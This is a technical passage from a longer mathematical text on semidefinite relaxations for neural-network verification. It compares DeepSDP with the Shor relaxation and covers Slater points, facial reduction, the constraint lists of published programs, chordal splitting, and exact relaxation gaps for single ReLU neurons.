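The equality proof in the previous section rules out a gap between the primal and dual values for these networks, with or without activation bounds. Ueda and colleagues worry that such a gap may arise without a Slater point, so a solver may not be able to confirm that a solution is optimal.

A primal-dual interior-point solver keeps both G and the slack matrix M positive definite as it approaches the optimum. If no feasible G is positive definite, the solver cannot do this, and optimal multipliers may not exist. Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz (2017) add in *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* that small changes in the data can make a problem without strict feasibility infeasible, as happened with −y² ≥ ε.

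The deep networks in these experiments probably did have Slater points, though. An always-inactive neuron rules out a Slater point only if the constraints force its diagonal entry, E[y²], to zero. Ueda and colleagues removed the neurons whose upper bound from α-CROWN was zero. Any inactive neuron that remained had a positive upper bound u, so the constraint y(u − y) ≥ 0 allows E[y²] to be positive.

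The earlier construction of a Slater point also extends to activation bounds. It requires an input inside the box at which every active neuron lies strictly between its limits and every inactive neuron has a positive upper limit. If the input vectors are close enough to multiples of e, the entries of G stay close to the values the network produces on that input, so the strict activation bounds remain strict. For an inactive neuron with limits 0 and u, we also need E[y²] < uy. We can meet this condition because the sphere for the ReLU equation contains points with y > 0 and E[y²] as small as we like compared with y. The limits from α-CROWN are usually loose, so a suitable input should normally exist. If it does, and no neuron has only zero incoming weights, the relaxation has a Slater point at any depth.

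The smallest eigenvalue of G can still be tiny. Suppose the activation bounds keep a neuron's output y between p and q, with midpoint c. In lifted form, they require E[(y − c)²] ≤ ¼(q − p)². The left-hand side is wᵀGw, where w has −c as its first entry, 1 in the entry for y and zeros elsewhere. Since w has length at least 1, the smallest eigenvalue is at most ¼(q − p)². If the bounds are 0.0001 apart, it is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is close to the averages for eight layers.

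This limit depends on the units. If we subtract c from y and measure the difference in units of 0.0001, the limit becomes ¼, but this does not affect whether a positive definite G exists. D-Scale divides by the upper bound without subtracting the midpoint, so a neuron output between 0.3 and 0.3001 is scaled to a value between 0.9997 and 1, which is still hard to tell apart from the constant 1.

The measurements are consistent with a tiny interior. On MNIST, the average value falls by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two extra layers, up to eight layers. Another factor of 23 would put it near 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers. The reported value there is −4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true value can't be negative when the relaxation is feasible, so the error is at least 4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is larger than the extrapolated value.

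Ueda and colleagues also repeated the test with some constraints removed. Without the ReLU equations, the average value stayed positive at every depth but fell to 6.38 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 16 layers. In that version, the activation bounds are almost the only constraints that limit the eigenvalue, so narrow activation ranges are a likely cause. With limits on the inputs only, the average was −4.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 12 layers and −1.07 × 10⁻⁹ at 16. We have already shown that this version has a Slater point at every depth unless some neuron's incoming weights are all zero, so these negative values are almost certainly numerical errors.

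The test also does not reliably predict whether a solver will succeed. B-Remove uses the version that limits only the inputs, and it solved every 12-layer problem in ordinary precision, although its images were larger than those in the eigenvalue test.

The theoretical limit on the eigenvalue doesn't explain the effect of depth either. The factor 1 + Tᵢ is at least 1, so the limit can't fall below the smallest sum of squares of any neuron's bias and incoming weights. To account for the value of 3.52 × 10⁻⁹ at eight layers, some neuron would need a bias and incoming weights all smaller than about 0.00006 in magnitude.

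Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier research that have 100 neurons per layer, using one problem for each and ordinary precision. The values were 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, 5.29 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.26 × 10⁻⁵ for the three two-layer networks and −1.80 × 10⁻⁴ for the nine-layer network. They interpret all four as a loss of strict feasibility. But the two positive values are larger than the MNIST average for two layers in their main experiment, where they accept that Slater points exist, and the errors in the negative values are again at least as large as the values themselves.

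The practical advice is still to delete quadratic activation bounds in deep problems. They made these problems much harder to solve, and deleting them helped far more than any other remedy. The likely reason is poor numerical conditioning, since a duality gap is ruled out and a complete loss of the interior is improbable.

### Facial reduction

Facial reduction is a standard remedy for programs that actually lack a Slater point. It finds directions in which every feasible matrix is zero and rewrites the program without them. Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz trace the method to work that Jonathan Borwein and Henry Wolkowicz began in 1978.

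Facial reduction relies on a theorem that *Implicit Redundancy and Degeneracy in Conic Program* (2024) treats as central to the algorithm. For a feasible semidefinite program written with equations only, exactly one of the following holds: the program has a Slater point, or some weighted sum of its equations gives a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix Z with ⟨Z, G⟩ = 0 for every feasible G. In the second case ZG = 0, by the argument we used for complementary slackness, so every feasible G can be written in terms of a smaller matrix. If the smaller program still has no Slater point, we repeat the step. The minimum number of steps needed is the singularity degree, as *Singularity degree of non-facially exposed faces* (2022) explains.

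In the example with a bound of zero, one step of facial reduction is enough. The activation bound E[y²] ≤ 0 gives a Z with 1 in the y² entry and zeros elsewhere. Removing the row and column for y leaves a matrix for 1 and x alone, which has a Slater point at x = −½ and E[x²] = ⅜. The objective is now 0, so DeepSDP certifies d = 0 with all its multipliers equal to zero. For an inactive neuron, facial reduction therefore amounts to deleting the neuron, as the usual preprocessing does.

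Ueda and colleagues decided against facial reduction. They point out that finding each Z means solving another semidefinite program, which may also be numerically difficult, and that the techniques don't always reach a strictly feasible problem. The full procedure does reach one in exact arithmetic, because each step makes the problem smaller, but approximate versions can stop early. Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz agree that numerical error makes such preprocessing difficult in general, though they find it works well when the directions to remove can be read from the problem's structure. Ueda and colleagues leave a version tailored to neural networks for future research.

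The previous section's doubts provide a stronger reason. If the relaxation has a Slater point with a tiny eigenvalue, no suitable Z exists and facial reduction has nothing to remove. Recentring and rescaling the neurons would address the tiny eigenvalue more directly.

### Relaxations that do not need a Slater point

Some other relaxations attain their dual bounds even when Slater's condition fails. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, study relaxations that replace each activation function separately with a convex region around its graph. For a ReLU whose pre-activation lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the smallest such region is the triangle

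> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This family does not include the Shor relaxation. The family leaves out interactions between neurons in the same layer, which the Shor relaxation can take into account, but neither is always tighter. For the neuron on [−1, 0] without activation bounds, the Shor bound is ⅛, while the smallest convex region gives the exact value of 0.

Salman and colleagues prove that the primal and dual values are equal for their whole family, and that optimal multipliers exist, provided the functions bounding each region have limited slopes. Changing the constraints by a small amount ε can then lower the optimal value of their minimisation problem by at most a fixed multiple of ε. This bound replaces Slater's condition in the usual separation argument. The Shor relaxation has no such guarantee, since in the example with a bound of zero, a change of ε moved the value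 by about √ε.

They give two examples to show why they avoid Slater's condition. One is a neuron with weight 0 and bias −1, so that z is always −1, although the verifier knows only that z lies between −1 and 1. The lower and upper edges of the region meet at z = −1, so y can't lie strictly between them. The Shor relaxation has no Slater point here either, because the ReLU equation forces E[y²] = −y and so y = 0. But DeepSDP still attains the bound of 0 with λ = 1:

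> 0 − y = y(−1 − y) + y².

The other example can arise in branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases by fixing neurons as active or inactive. Here x is between −1 and 1, y₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = y₁ − 1. The case z₂ ≥ 0 forces y₁ = 1, so again no point is strictly feasible. Salman and colleagues proved that optimal multipliers exist for their relaxations.

DeepSDP has no optimal multipliers when bounding y₂ = max(0, z₂) if the only added constraint is z₂ ≥ 0. The true maximum and the Shor bound are both 0. But if we relax the input constraint from E[x²] ≤ 1 to E[x²] ≤ 1 + ε, the Shor relaxation allows y₂ = ½√ε. One solution that reaches this value represents both x and y₁ by e + √ε·h, where h is a unit vector perpendicular to e, and represents y₂ by ½√ε(e + h). As before, a rise proportional to √ε rules out optimal multipliers.

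Branch-and-bound can avoid this by also adding the linear equation y₂ = z₂, which records that the neuron is active. The objective then becomes y₁ − 1, and the identity that proved y ≤ 1 for a single neuron on [−1, 1] certifies the bound of 0 exactly.

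## When the two programs use different constraints

When published DeepSDP and Shor bounds differ, it is usually because the two programs use different constraints and so are not duals of each other. Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the Shor relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues on random networks with one to five hidden layers, and DeepSDP had the lower average bound at every depth. If the two programs were duals, weak duality would put the DeepSDP bound at or above the Shor bound. So unless numerical error explains the difference, DeepSDP used at least one constraint that the Shor relaxation lacked. Fazlyab and colleagues don't report which of their optional constraints they used, so the comparison doesn't show what made the bounds lower.

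### One multiplier for each constraint

Each constraint in the Shor relaxation needs its own multiplier in DeepSDP. A new constraint ⟨U, G⟩ ≥ 0 with multiplier τ ≥ 0 adds the term −τU to the slack matrix. Fixing τ at zero removes U from the LMI, which is the same as deleting the constraint from the Shor relaxation.

Adding the new constraint only to the Shor relaxation may lower its bound while leaving the DeepSDP bound unchanged, and the difference looks like a duality gap. Adding it only to DeepSDP may lower the DeepSDP bound below the Shor bound.

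Forcing two multipliers to be equal also weakens the primal. The terms τ₁U₁ + τ₂U₂ become τ(U₁ + U₂), so the matching Shor relaxation requires only the sum of the two expressions to be nonnegative, even if one is negative.

### Three published lists

All three programs below use the quadratic box constraints and the global ReLU constraints. They differ in what they add.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer repeated-nonlinearity constraints for any pair of neurons, in the same layer or in different ones, and local constraints for neurons whose state is known in advance. Besides the linear equations y = z and y = 0 described earlier, the local constraints include (y − z)² = 0 for an always-active neuron and y² = 0 for an always-inactive one. After lifting, the linear equation y = z makes only two averages equal, while E[(y − z)²] = 0 makes the row of G for y match the combination of rows that represents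 z. For a neuron with a known state, the local constraints are therefore stronger than the global ones, although Azuma and colleagues describe them as weaker and leave them out of their version of DeepSDP.

It is better to implement the local constraints from the proof by Fazlyab and colleagues than from the matrix in their lemma, which omits the λᵢ term for yᵢ². Without that term, and with λᵢ free in sign, some runs of the network violate the constraint, so the resulting bound may be invalid.

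Raghunathan and colleagues compute quadratic activation bounds by interval arithmetic and add them to every hidden layer except the last. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues introduced LayerSDP in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, and Ueda and colleagues tested it on deep networks. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio write out its constraints in full in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. LayerSDP has activation bounds on every hidden layer, and its linear cuts are the upper edges of the triangles around each ReLU.

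| Added constraint | Original DeepSDP | Shor relaxation of 2018 | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated nonlinearity | optional, any pair | no | no |
| Equations for neurons with a known state | optional | no | linear ones, through the triangle |
| Quadratic activation bounds | not in its ReLU constraints | all hidden layers but the last | all hidden layers |
| Upper edge of the triangle | no | no | yes |

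DeepSDP's full list of constraints neither contains the other two lists nor is contained in them, so nothing guarantees which program will give the smaller bound on a given network.

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, use the term "strengthening constraints" for additions such as activation bounds and the triangle relaxation. Every run of the network already satisfies these constraints, so they don't change the exact problem, but they can exclude matrices from a relaxation's feasible set. Lan and colleagues add a constraint (t − p)(q − t) ≥ 0 for each neuron, where t is a weighted sum of the neuron's value and the values feeding it, and p and q are the limits on t. They take the weights from an eigenvector of the matrix for the ReLU equation. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural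 Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, generate cuts with the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies known inequalities together and replaces the products with entries of the lifted matrix. When any of these constraints are added to the relaxation, a DeepSDP program needs a new multiplier for each one to remain its dual.

### Where the repeated-nonlinearity constraints come from

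The graph of the ReLU is flat for negative inputs and has slope 1 for positive inputs, so a straight line between any two of its points has a slope between 0 and 1. For two neurons with zᵢ ≠ zⱼ, let r = (yᵢ − yⱼ)/(zᵢ − zⱼ) be this slope. Then

> (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − yᵢ + yⱼ) = r(1 − r)(zᵢ − zⱼ)² ≥ 0.

If zᵢ = zⱼ, the product is zero. The argument requires both neurons to apply the same function, but it holds for any input set and whichever layers the neurons are in.

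*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) rejects this kind of coupling, citing a counterexample as proof that, for activation functions with bounded slopes, each neuron must have its own constraint. The derivation above shows that the objection doesn't apply to two values of the same ReLU. It would apply if the two neurons could use different functions. For example, if the first returns its input and the second always returns 0, then at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2 the product is 1 · (1 − 2 − 1) = −2. The coupling also fails for changes between two inputs. If z₁ rises from 0 to 1 and z₂ from −2 to 0, the ReLU outputs change by 1 and 0, and the same formula applied to the changes gives −2 again.

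The constraint has a simpler form if we write mᵢ = yᵢ − zᵢ for the amount by which the ReLU raises its input. Since yᵢmᵢ = 0 for every neuron, expanding the product leaves

> yᵢmⱼ + yⱼmᵢ ≥ 0.

Both terms are nonnegative for any values the network produces. The semidefinite relaxation that Brown and colleagues study requires each term, and every other product of this kind, to be nonnegative separately, so it implies every repeated-nonlinearity constraint. DeepSDP uses a single multiplier for the sum of the two terms.

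A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons, too many to include in practice. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most pairs didn't tighten the bounds in their experiments, but they had no method for predicting which ones would. Pairs from different layers were very effective, while pairs within a layer made no visible difference. The next two examples show that their result for pairs within a layer doesn't always hold.

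### An example with an unbounded input

Consider

> f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), where x can be any real number.

The function is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there, so its maximum is 1. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two neurons' outputs.

With only the global ReLU constraints, both bounds are infinite. DeepSDP has no feasible multipliers because the diagonal entry for x² is zero, as in the earlier example with linear input constraints.

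Let v = (1, x, y₁, y₂). For any R ≥ 1, averaging vvᵀ over the vectors (1, R, R + 1, 0) and (1, −R, 0, 0) gives a feasible point of the Shor relaxation. In the first vector, y₂ should be R, but y₂ = 0 also solves the ReLU equation. The constraint y₂ ≥ x would rule this out, but after lifting it applies only to the averages of x and y₂, which are both 0. The objective is ½(R + 1), which grows without limit as R increases.

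Now couple the two neurons. Let t = y₁ − y₂, which is also the network's output. The pre-activations differ by 1, so the repeated-nonlinearity constraint is t(1 − t) ≥ 0. In the Shor relaxation this means E[t²] ≤ E[t]. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so E[t]² ≤ E[t] and the bound is at most 1. DeepSDP proves the same bound with a multiplier of 1 on the coupling and zero on everything else:

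> 1 − t = t(1 − t) + (t − 1)².

The network reaches 1 at x = 0, so both programs are exact.

A bounded input set is therefore sufficient for the two bounds to be equal, but not necessary. Here the Shor relaxation is the program with a Slater point. Running the network on the inputs −3, −2, −½ and 1 gives four vectors that span the space, and the coupling constraint holds strictly at x = −½.

### One network under five lists

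Bounded inputs guarantee that the two programs agree when their lists match, but the value they agree on still depends on the list. Take

> f(x) = max(0, x) − ¾max(0, x + 1), with x between −1 and 3.

The true maximum is 0, at both ends of the interval. With the box and the global ReLU constraints alone, both programs return ⅛. To see why, recall the geometric picture of a single neuron, which gives y₁ ≤ ½(x + √(2x + 3)) for this interval. Combining this with y₂ ≥ x + 1 gives

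> y₁ − ¾y₂ ≤ ⅛ − ⅛(√(2x + 3) − 2)².

The right-hand side reaches ⅛ at x = ½, and the following matrix attains it:

| G | 1 | x | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½ | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| x | ½ | 4 | 5/2 | 9/2 |
| y₁ | 5/4 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 15/4 |
| y₂ | 3/2 | 9/2 | 15/4 | 6 |

Adding different constraints to both programs has the following effects:

| Addition to the box and global ReLU constraints | Bound from both programs |
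|---|---|
| None | ⅛ |
| Quadratic activation bounds, 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 4 | ⅛ |
| Local constraints for the second neuron, which is always active | ⅛ |
| Upper edge of the triangle for the first neuron | 0 |
| Repeated-nonlinearity constraint | 0 |

The activation bounds don't exclude G, because E[y₁²] = 5/2 is below 3 · 5/4 and E[y₂²] = 6 equals 4 · 3/2. The local constraints don't exclude it either, because the last row of G is the sum of the first two. The triangle relaxation gives y₁ ≤ ¾(x + 1), and since x + 1 ≤ y₂, the objective can't be positive.

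The repeated-nonlinearity constraint removes G, for which the coupled product averages −¾. DeepSDP then proves the exact bound with the identity

> ¾y₂ − y₁ = (1/16)(x + 1)(3 − x) + ½y₁(x − y₁) − ¼y₂(x + 1 − y₂) + ¼(y₂ − x − 1) + ½(y₁ − y₂)(y₂ − y₁ − 1) + (y₁ − ½y₂ − ¼x − ¼)².

Here λ₂ = −¼, so a version of DeepSDP that requires λ ≥ 0 would not find this proof.

If one paper reported DeepSDP with the coupling and another reported the Shor relaxation without it, their bounds for the same network would be 0 and ⅛, and the supposed dual would have the smaller bound. If instead the Shor relaxation had the triangle and DeepSDP had only the global constraints, DeepSDP would give ⅛ and the Shor relaxation 0, which would look like a duality gap of ⅛.

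### How much activation bounds help

Activation bounds made no difference in that example, but they can help even with a single neuron. Let f(x) = max(0, x) with x between −9 and 1. The true maximum is 1, but with only the box and the global ReLU constraints both programs return 25/16. DeepSDP's proof is

> 25/16 − y = (1/16)(x + 9)(1 − x) + ¼y(x − y) + ¼(y − ½x − 2)².

The Shor relaxation reaches the same value with x = −⅞, E[x²] = 16 and E[xy] = E[y²] = 25/4. But E[y²] can't exceed 1 for a neuron whose output lies between 0 and 1. The activation bound y(1 − y) ≥ 0 requires E[y²] ≤ y, which lowers both bounds to 1. Repeated-nonlinearity constraints can't help because there is only one neuron.

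In deeper networks, the effect can determine whether the method is useful. On handwritten digits, Raghunathan and colleagues report that their relaxation leaves more than 90% of images uncertified if they remove the activation bounds and keep the input box and global ReLU constraints. They don't name the network, but only one of their three has more than one hidden layer and therefore has activation bounds to remove. With the bounds in place, 18% of images were uncertified on that network.

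This result weakens the case for deleting the bounds, which Ueda and colleagues did to avoid numerical problems in deep but much narrower networks. Both versions give a valid bound, so a verifier could try both and keep the lower one.

### The shape of the output set

The output set can also prevent the two programs from being duals. So far DeepSDP has fixed the direction c and minimised the offset d, which certifies a half-space. This program is the dual of a single Shor relaxation. The same holds for a ball with a fixed centre a and a free squared radius r, because finding the smallest r with ‖f(x) − a‖² ≤ r is the dual of maximising ‖f(x) − a‖², which is quadratic and so still linear in G when lifted.

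If d is fixed too, DeepSDP has nothing to minimise and only tests whether suitable multipliers exist. Fixing d removes the multiplier for the condition G₁₁ = 1, so the dual of the test maximises ⟨C, G⟩ − dG₁₁ with G₁₁ free. Scaling G scales this objective, so its supremum is either 0 or infinity. It is infinite if any matrix in the original Shor relaxation has ⟨C, G⟩ above d. The test succeeds for every d above the DeepSDP bound and fails for every d below it. At the bound, the result depends on whether optimal multipliers exist.

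For a polytope, Fazlyab and colleagues solve a separate program for each side, with its own multipliers. Each program is the dual of its own Shor relaxation. Sharing one set of multipliers across all the sides would reduce the number of variables, but the lifted matrices for the different sides would then have to satisfy the constraints only in total.

Fazlyab and colleagues also optimise over ellipsoids. They write an ellipsoid as the set of outputs w with ‖Aw + b‖ ≤ 1, and minimise −log det A to make its volume as small as possible. The matrix A and the vector b are unknowns alongside the multipliers, so there is no fixed objective matrix C for a Shor relaxation.

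This program still has a dual, but its objective isn't linear. For a given G with G₁₁ = 1, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the m outputs, which is their matrix of second moments minus the products of their means. Attach the multiplier τG to the LMI, with τ > 0. When G satisfies the lifted constraints, minimising the Lagrangian over the constraint multipliers leaves

> −log det A + τ(E‖Af + b‖² − 1).

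The best b centres the ellipsoid on the mean output, and the best A satisfies A² = (2τΣ)⁻¹. Maximising over τ then gives τ = m/2 and the dual objective ½ log det(mΣ). The dual solution is therefore the lifted matrix whose outputs are most spread out.

The choice of shape affects accuracy even with one output, where an ellipsoid is just an interval. For f(x) = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, two half-space programs give the exact output set, from 0 to 1. With the same constraints, the ellipsoid program returns the interval from −1 to 1. It can't find a shorter one because the average of vvᵀ over (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) is feasible, and its output has variance 1. The second vector has a negative output, but y ≥ 0 applies only to the average. The proof for the longer interval is

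> 1 − y² = (1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + (x − y)².

Adding y(1 − y) ≥ 0 makes the ellipsoid program exact too. Azuma and colleagues mention the choice of output sets as a separate source of inaccuracy, but their exactness results don't cover it.

### Splitting the LMI into smaller blocks

DeepSDP's slack matrix has a row for every input and hidden neuron, so solving the LMI takes a lot of computation for large networks. With a linear objective and the global ReLU constraints, the blocks linking non-neighbouring layers are zero. Xue and colleagues use these zeros to replace the large LMI with several small ones.

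Xue and colleagues represent the matrix as a graph, with a node for each row and an edge wherever an entry may be nonzero. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that aren't next to each other in the cycle. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no other node can be added. They use a known theorem that a matrix with a chordal graph is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each zero outside one maximal clique. Here, each maximal clique contains the constant 1 and two neighbouring layers. For a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, ten blocks of 201 rows each replace one matrix of 1,101 rows.

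A sum of positive semidefinite blocks is always positive semidefinite, so any split gives a valid bound. By the theorem, the split doesn't loosen the bound if the graph is chordal.

LayerSDP uses the same idea on the primal side. It has one lifted matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires consecutive matrices to agree on the entries they share. The geometric picture explains why this does not loosen the relaxation. The entries of each small matrix are dot products of vectors. Consecutive matrices have the same dot products for their shared layer, so we can rotate one set of vectors until the shared vectors coincide. Repeating this along the network gives one set of vectors for all the layers, and their dot products form a full matrix G.

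The agreement conditions have multipliers too, which determine how each shared entry of the slack matrix is divided between two blocks. The earlier network with y₁ = max(0, 2x) and y₂ = max(0, 3y₁) has a common bound of 6, and the squares in its proof were

> 3(x − ½y₁)² + ¾(y₁ − ⅓y₂)² + (1/12)(y₂ − 6)².

The first square belongs to the block for x and y₁, and the other two belong to the block for y₁ and y₂. The entry for y₁² is 3/2, split equally so that each block gets ¾. If a program always assigned the whole entry to the first block, the second block's diagonal entry for y₁² would be zero. That would force λ₂ = 0, and no multipliers would be feasible. In the primal, this is the same as letting the two small matrices have different values for E[y₁²], and the bound rises from 6 to infinity.

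Splitting can also loosen the bound when the graph isn't chordal. Suppose the specification limits ‖f(x) − x‖, which multiplies the inputs by the last hidden layer. With three or more hidden layers, the input and hidden layers then form a ring with no shortcuts. Suppose there are four layers in the ring, each with one unit vector, and the dot products of neighbours are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pair is possible on its own, but the first three products make all four vectors equal, which contradicts the last. A program that constrains only neighbouring pairs would allow these values. Adding edges until the graph is chordal fixes this, but makes the blocks larger. Xue and colleagues prove that DeepSDP has a lossless decomposition for any quadratic specification on the inputs and outputs, and that further constraints linking only neighbouring layers fit into the same blocks.

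Repeated-nonlinearity constraints fit into the small blocks only if both neurons are in the same layer. If neuron i is in the first hidden layer and neuron j is in the second, their constraint contains the product yⱼzᵢ, which multiplies the second layer by the inputs. The pairs that Fazlyab and colleagues found most useful therefore fill in the zeros that make the small blocks possible. A verifier has to use larger blocks or fix the multipliers for those pairs at zero, and fixing them may loosen the bound. Xue and colleagues' claim that splitting loses no accuracy is correct for the DeepSDP program they start from, which has no repeated-nonlinearity constraints.

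## Equal bounds are not always exact bounds

When DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation give the same bound, that bound can still be above the network's true maximum. The error in a DeepSDP bound has two parts:

> DeepSDP bound − true maximum = (DeepSDP bound − Shor bound) + (Shor bound − true maximum).

The first part is the duality gap and the second is the relaxation gap. Either can be zero when the other is not. In the earlier three-variable problem with x² ≤ 0, the Shor relaxation was exact but its dual did not give the exact value. ReLU networks on bounded input sets usually have no duality gap but a positive relaxation gap. Better multipliers can't reduce a relaxation gap, so a verifier has to add constraints or divide the problem into cases to reduce it.

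### Rank one and collinear vectors

The Shor bound is exact if and only if some optimal G has rank one. A feasible G of rank one equals vvᵀ for some v = (1, x, y) that satisfies the original quadratic constraints. This v comes from a real run of the network, so the objective value of G can't exceed the true maximum. Conversely, if the bound is exact, the matrix vvᵀ for the worst allowed input is optimal, and it has rank one.

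Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, restates this condition using the earlier geometric picture, where the entries of G are dot products of vectors and the vector e represents the constant 1. G has rank one exactly when all these vectors are collinear (on one line through the origin). Each vector is then a multiple of e, and the multiple is the value of the corresponding input or neuron.

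The relaxation lets the vectors point in other directions, which is where its error comes from. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z has the vector s, so that z = s·e. The ReLU constraints then allow the neuron's output y to be anywhere from max(0, z) up to ½(z + |s|). The height of this range is

> ½(z + |s|) − max(0, z) = ½(|s| − |z|),

which is zero only if s is a multiple of e. Zhang calls the region of allowed output vectors a spherical cap, and Ma and Sojoudi use its height as a limit on the error in that neuron's value.

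Zhang's definition of a tight relaxation is stricter than an exact bound because it requires the rank-one solution to be the only optimal one. Zhang requires this because interior-point solvers converge to an optimal G of the highest possible rank, so they find a rank-one solution only if no other solution is optimal. For example, the network max(0, x) − ¾max(0, x + 1) on [−1, 3] reaches its maximum of 0 at both ends of the interval. With the repeated-nonlinearity constraint, the Shor bound is also 0, so it is exact. But the average of the two endpoints' matrices vvᵀ is also optimal and has rank two, so the relaxation is not tight by Zhang's definition.

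If the solution G has rank one, its first row contains an allowed input that reaches the bound, so the bound is exact and the verifier can decide whether the property holds. If G has a higher rank, the bound may or may not be exact.

### The exact answer for one neuron

For one neuron with only the global ReLU constraints, we can calculate the relaxation gap exactly. Let f = max(0, z), where z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 over the input set, so the true maximum of f is u.

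The quadratic constraint on a single input, (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, puts the input's vector inside the ball whose diameter runs from l·e to u·e. If z is a weighted sum of several inputs from a box, the balls for the inputs add up to a ball for s with its diameter from l·e to u·e. The same is true if the inputs come from a ball. In each case the constraint on s is

> |s|² ≤ (l + u)z − lu.

Let r be the largest length this allows, so r² = (l + u)z − lu. As z moves from u to l, r moves from u to −l. The Shor bound is the largest value of ½(z + r).

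If l + u ≥ 0, r doesn't fall as z rises, so the maximum is at z = u, where ½(z + r) = u. If l + u is negative, write k = −(l + u) and substitute z = −(r² + lu)/k:

> ½(z + r) = ½r − r²/(2k) − lu/(2k).

This is a downward parabola in r with its peak at r = ½k, while the smallest allowed r is u. If ½k ≤ u, which is the same as −l ≤ 3u, the best choice is r = u and the value is again u. Otherwise the peak is within the allowed range, and its value is (k² − 4lu)/(8k). Since (l + u)² − 4lu = (u − l)², the result is

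> Shor bound = u if −l ≤ 3u, and (u − l)²/(8|l + u|) otherwise.

| Range of z | True maximum | Bound from both programs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 to ½ | ½ | 81/112 ≈ 0.723 |
| −9 to 1 | 1 | 25/16 ≈ 1.563 |
| −100 to 1 | 1 | 10201/792 ≈ 12.88 |

For a fixed u, the bound grows roughly like −l/8, so the gap has no upper limit. Making l more negative only adds inputs at which the neuron returns 0, but those inputs allow a longer vector s, and the relaxation can raise y by giving s a larger component perpendicular to the vector that represents the constant 1. The second formula also gives the earlier bound of ⅛ for a neuron on [−1, 0].

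DeepSDP has the same threshold. If z is the input x itself, and γ = 1/(u − l), λ = 1/u, ν = η = 0 and d = u, the slack matrix M sends the vector (1, u, u) to zero, so M is positive semidefinite exactly when its block for x and y is. That block has rows (γ, −½λ) and (−½λ, λ), so it is positive semidefinite exactly when γ ≥ ¼λ, which is equivalent to −l ≤ 3u.

Beyond the threshold, the best multipliers are γ = 1/(2k) and λ = 2/k. For the range from −4 to ½, they give the proof

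> 81/112 − y = (1/7)(x + 4)(½ − x) + (4/7)y(x − y) + (4/7)(y − ½x − ⅞)².

Azuma and colleagues prove that DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron when the centre of the pre-activation interval is nonnegative, that is, when l + u ≥ 0. The formula shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the bound is also exact for the interval from −3 to 1, whose centre is −1.

If we minimise the neuron's output instead, the bound is exact for every interval, because the linear constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z give y ≥ max(0, l). Only neurons that raise the objective can cause a gap here.

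Azuma and colleagues show that for one hidden layer and a box, exactness reduces to the single-neuron case when the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then has its own input, and the problem splits into separate problems that share only the constant 1. The relaxation gap is the sum of the neurons' gaps, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight if the weight is positive.

### When the nearest input is the unknown

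Zhang's theorems concern a problem related to maximising the output over a fixed input set. Zhang fixes a target for the last hidden layer and looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the layer within a distance ρ of that target. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of that change.

For one neuron with target output 1 and a starting input x̂ below zero, Zhang finds that the relaxation is loose when ρ is between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. With x̂ = −1 and ρ = ¾, the output must reach ¼, so the input must move from −1 to ¼, a distance of 1.25. The relaxation's solution is instead an input vector with x = −⅛ and length ¾, which gives a distance of ¼√21, about 1.146. For the same x̂, the relaxation is exact if ρ is less than ½. As in the bound on a single neuron's output, the error appears when the relaxation allows a positive output from a vector whose component along e is negative.

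For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight if ρ is small compared with the smallest entry of the target and the starting point isn't too far away. The precise conditions involve the inverse of WWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix. This inverse exists only if the rows of W are linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs.

Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose for networks with several hidden layers. It is guaranteed to be exact only in the trivial case where the starting input already meets the target. The ordinary verification problem, where the unsafe outputs form a half-space, is the limit of this problem as the target ball becomes infinitely large, and Zhang concludes that the relaxation is generally loose there too. It can still be exact for some networks, such as the earlier one with y₁ = max(0, 2x) and y₂ = max(0, 3y₁), which has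 two hidden layers and an exact bound of 6.

### Six neurons and a disc

One hidden layer is enough for a gap even if the input set is centred at zero and the neurons have no biases. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the unit vectors in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let the network add up six neurons:

> f(x) = Σₖ [max(0, wₖ·x) + max(0, −wₖ·x)] = |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|, with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The vectors satisfy w₂ = w₁ + w₃, so the largest of the three absolute values always equals the sum of the other two. The output is therefore twice the largest value. That value is at most 1 on the disc, so the true maximum is 2, reached for example at x = w₁.

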